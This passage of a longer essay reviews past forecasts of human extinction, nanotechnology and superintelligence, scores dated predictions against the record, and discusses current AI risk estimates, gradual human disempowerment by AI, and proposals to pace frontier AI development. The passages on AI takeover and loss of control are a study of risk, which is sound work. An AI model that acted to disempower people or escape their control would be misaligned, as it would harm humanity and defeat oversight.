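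Extinction is easier to define than enslavement or stagnation. It means a population of zero, while people disagree about how much surveillance makes a tyranny or how slow progress must be to count as stopped. Extinction is also permanent, whereas someone predicting a permanent dictatorship has to say how long it must last to count. Political disagreements among transhumanists made it even harder to agree on definitions of the other two.

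Forecasters could have overcome these difficulties. Caplan did so by specifying a type of government and a period of a thousand years. A forecaster of stagnation could have asked whether average income in 2100 would be any higher than in 2000. Sandberg and Bostrom chose thresholds of a million and a billion deaths, which are just as arbitrary.

Some writers may have left out the other futures because they expected them to be temporary. Yudkowsky recognised only two stable outcomes, superintelligence and extinction, so in his view a tyranny or a dark age would eventually give way to one of them. That would also explain why Bostrom paid little attention to crunches, but not why he gave no figure for shrieks, which he thought lasting and fairly likely.

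The Oxford poll suggests a more mundane explanation, which is that the people who wrote the questions thought of disasters as events that kill. Every risk on their list was a cause of death. The list didn't include totalitarian world government, but Sandberg and Bostrom report that several respondents added it when invited to name other risks. Those respondents evidently took it seriously, but nobody had asked them to estimate its probability.

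A future can look unlikely just because nobody has given it a number. Caplan's yearly rate is about a forty-fifth of the survey's, but his definition excludes rule by machines, tyranny in a world of several countries, and a world dictatorship that lasts only nine hundred years, so the table can't show that extinction is forty-five times as likely as lasting oppression.

### The forecasts with dates

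Several predictions from these years have deadlines that have passed or are close.

| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| War with nanotechnology (Yudkowsky, 1999) | Before 2015 | Didn't happen |
| Nanotechnology arrives (Yudkowsky, 2000) | 95% chance between 2002 and 2020 | Didn't happen |
| Breakthrough needed for assemblers (Joy, 2000) | "Quite likely" by 2020 | Didn't happen |
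| First assembler (guess in Bostrom's FAQ, 2003) | 2008 to 2028 | About two years left |
| The Singularity Institute's AI surpasses humans (2000) | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Didn't happen |
| Superhuman intelligence (Vinge, 1993) | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
| Uploading (Yudkowsky, 2000) | 2040 | Still open |

Most of the failed forecasts involve nanotechnology. Chemists and engineers now make many useful things at the scale of molecules, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or fought a war with one. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a research review, lists atomically precise manufacturing among technologies that people have theorised about but not developed.

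Yudkowsky's 95% range is the clearest test because it has both a probability and an end date. Ranges that deserved 95% confidence would miss at most one time in twenty, while ranges that deserved 50% would miss half the time. The miss therefore multiplies the odds that his ranges deserved 50% rather than 95% confidence by at least ten. But this is only one forecast, and Yudkowsky had also allowed in *The Plan to Singularity* that AI and nanotechnology might both develop at "a more relaxed rate". His institute called its own date for AI "only a guess".

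AI has come much closer to what Vinge expected, though later. METR (2026) reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models can complete half of a set of tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In November 2026, the month of METR's report, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Vinge's 1993 range looked bold for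 most of the years since, but it may turn out to be right.

AI has come before nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky wanted, but not in the way he planned. Garfinkel recounts a 2008 debate in which Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a self-improving program that a small team writes after a few deep insights. Hanson expected computing power and accumulated knowledge to matter more. AI companies have since spent vast sums on both, so Hanson's view fits the record better. The extropians doubted that any government could find a weapon-maker working with a speck of dust, but inspectors can see the data centres that the largest AI projects need, which changes the prospects for control.

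Forecasts about disease have been harder to score. Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that an act of bioterrorism or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties within six months, starting no later than the end of 2020. Covid-19 caused far more than a million, but whether Rees wins depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. The bet was still unsettled when UnHerd described it about eighteen months into the pandemic. The respondents at Oxford had put the chance of a pandemic killing a million people by 2100 at 60% for a natural one and 30% for an engineered one. Covid-19 reached that death toll within twelve years, but if the virus came from a laboratory that had not altered it, the pandemic would not clearly count as either natural or engineered.

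Rees also told his interviewer in 2003 that information technology was "benign", because it improves people's lives without using more raw materials. Few people who worry about the human future would now call it benign.

### What survival shows about a past risk

Humanity's survival to 2026 hardly tests most of these estimates. At Leslie's rate, humanity had about a 98% chance of surviving the thirty years since his book, and at the survey's rate it had a 96% chance of surviving since 2008. Even at Rees's much higher rate, civilisation had about an 85% chance of avoiding a great setback until now. Only Yudkowsky predicted enough danger for survival to be surprising.

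It would not have been very surprising, since he allowed up to a 30% chance. Take someone who in 1999 thought it equally likely that the true risk was 70% or 1%. Survival has a probability of 30% in the first case and 99% in the second, so after 2015 the chance that the risk had been 70% falls from 50% to

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.99) = 23%.

That is a substantial change but not a refutation.

Another difficulty is that if everyone had died in 2012, no one would be here to mark the forecast correct. Bostrom warned in 2002 that people can't infer from their own survival that their ancestors were safe, because anyone who asks must have had ancestors who survived. On this view, we were certain to observe survival, so observing it shouldn't change the 50% estimate.

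Whether survival so far should change the risk estimates depends on a question that Leslie and Olum also disagree about in the Doomsday argument. If a hundred planets each faced a 70% risk and another hundred each faced a 1% risk, people would survive on about 30 of the first group and 99 of the second. Someone who reasons like Olum counts their own existence as evidence, and so concludes that they probably live on one of the safer planets. Leslie's reasoning considers only what a living person should expect to see, so a survivor learns nothing about the risk from being alive if the planets are either all high-risk or all low-risk.

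Events that would precede an extinction provide better evidence than survival does, because the selection effect hides only the extinction itself. If Yudkowsky had been right about the technology and humanity had been lucky, the survivors would probably have seen assemblers, an arms race and perhaps a few narrow escapes. People have seen none of these. The absence of assemblers counts against his forecast however one reasons about observers, because people could easily have lived to see them built.

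It is weaker evidence against the claim that assemblers, if built, would lead to war. Nobody has tested that claim, and Gubrud's argument about rival powers with factories that quickly copy themselves is no stronger or weaker than it was in 1997.

The record of survival is much longer for natural dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the survival of the genus *Homo* to put the yearly risk of natural extinction below 1 in 870,000. At exactly that rate, our genus would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting two million years, so a much higher rate is hard to believe. The limit is about 0.01% a century, more than a thousand times less than the survey's 19%. The selection effect applies here too, although a species that barely survived would more likely be near the start of its history than two million years in. Seth Baum, another researcher on these risks,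 cautions that modern civilisation may be more fragile than bands of early humans were.

### Estimating something that has never happened

ÓhÉigeartaigh says nobody can give a firm probability of extinction because some dangers are extremely rare, some are entirely new, and some arise from several disasters acting together. Other species have died out, but humans are so different from them that researchers "must fumble in the dark with what we have".

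Research helps most with rare natural dangers. In 2002 Bostrom gave a rate of one impact every half a million years for asteroids and comets a kilometre or more across, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Astronomers have since tracked about 95% of the asteroids of that size, and the estimate for the coming century is now about 1 in 120,000. The estimate fell because astronomers found that the known asteroids will miss Earth, but no similar search can show whether a future weapon will work.

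Estimates for new technologies still rest on judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, which ÓhÉigeartaigh notes is close to the 19% of 2008. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Ord also relied on judgement and worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom. The respondents in 2008 gave 5.5% to nanotechnology and 5% to AI, while Ord gave 10% to AI and about 3% to engineered pandemics. The total stayed much the same even though nanotechnology had largely dropped out of it. This may be because the total partly reflects a general level of worry, or because AI really became more dangerous as nanotechnology receded. Ord claimed only to give the right order of magnitude, and the philosopher David Thorstad has argued that his figures for pandemics and climate change are too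 high.

ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly and knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could. Either might still contribute to extinction by leaving people too weak to deal with a later danger, such as an asteroid that a ruined country couldn't deflect. Adding up separate causes, as Bostrom's direct method does, leaves out such combinations.

### Present-day estimates and the dispute over pacing AI

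Most of the concern about extinction has moved to AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome. Like Bostrom's 25%, these estimates also cover some futures in which people survive. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports a more specific estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models low-risk. That is more than 1% a year, about fifteen times Leslie's rate and well below Yudkowsky's in 1999.

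Work on controlled futures has become more detailed but hasn't produced comparable numbers. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any machine seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, customers, voters and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, people would gradually lose influence, and a loss in one area would make it harder to resist losses in another. Drexler had made the point about states in 1986, and Kaczynski had described the gradual surrender of decisions. The newer argument is more worrying than Drexler's because the loss of control could happen without a cruel government, and it explains more precisely than Kaczynski's why each institution would stop serving human interests.

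In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill asks how good the future will be if humanity survives. He calculates the future's expected value by multiplying the chance of survival by the average value of the futures in which people survive. If the chance of survival is 90% and surviving futures are worth on average 20% of the best possible one, the expected value is 18% of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival to 95% increases this to 19%, while raising the average value to 30% increases it to 27%. The figures are illustrative, but they show how much one can miss by estimating only extinction, as Joy complained in 2000. They also require a judgement about which futures are best, on which Bostrom and his critics disagreed.

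The fear of stagnation survives mainly in arguments about how far to slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

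A 90-day delay is very short by the standards of the earlier debate. METR finds that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, so the delay is shorter than one doubling period. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban that could last for decades, and anyone who shares their view of the danger would think three months almost useless. But a few months could seem worthwhile to someone who thinks, as Bostrom assumed in his 2026 model, that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study.

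The proposal has drawn suspicion for other reasons too. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would be shaping the rules to suit itself. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement that month accusing Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Amodei's motives are relevant to who should write the rules, but they don't determine whether the rules would work. Unlike a 90-day wait, a government's power to block training would not expire by itself, and the law would have to specify who could overrule it.
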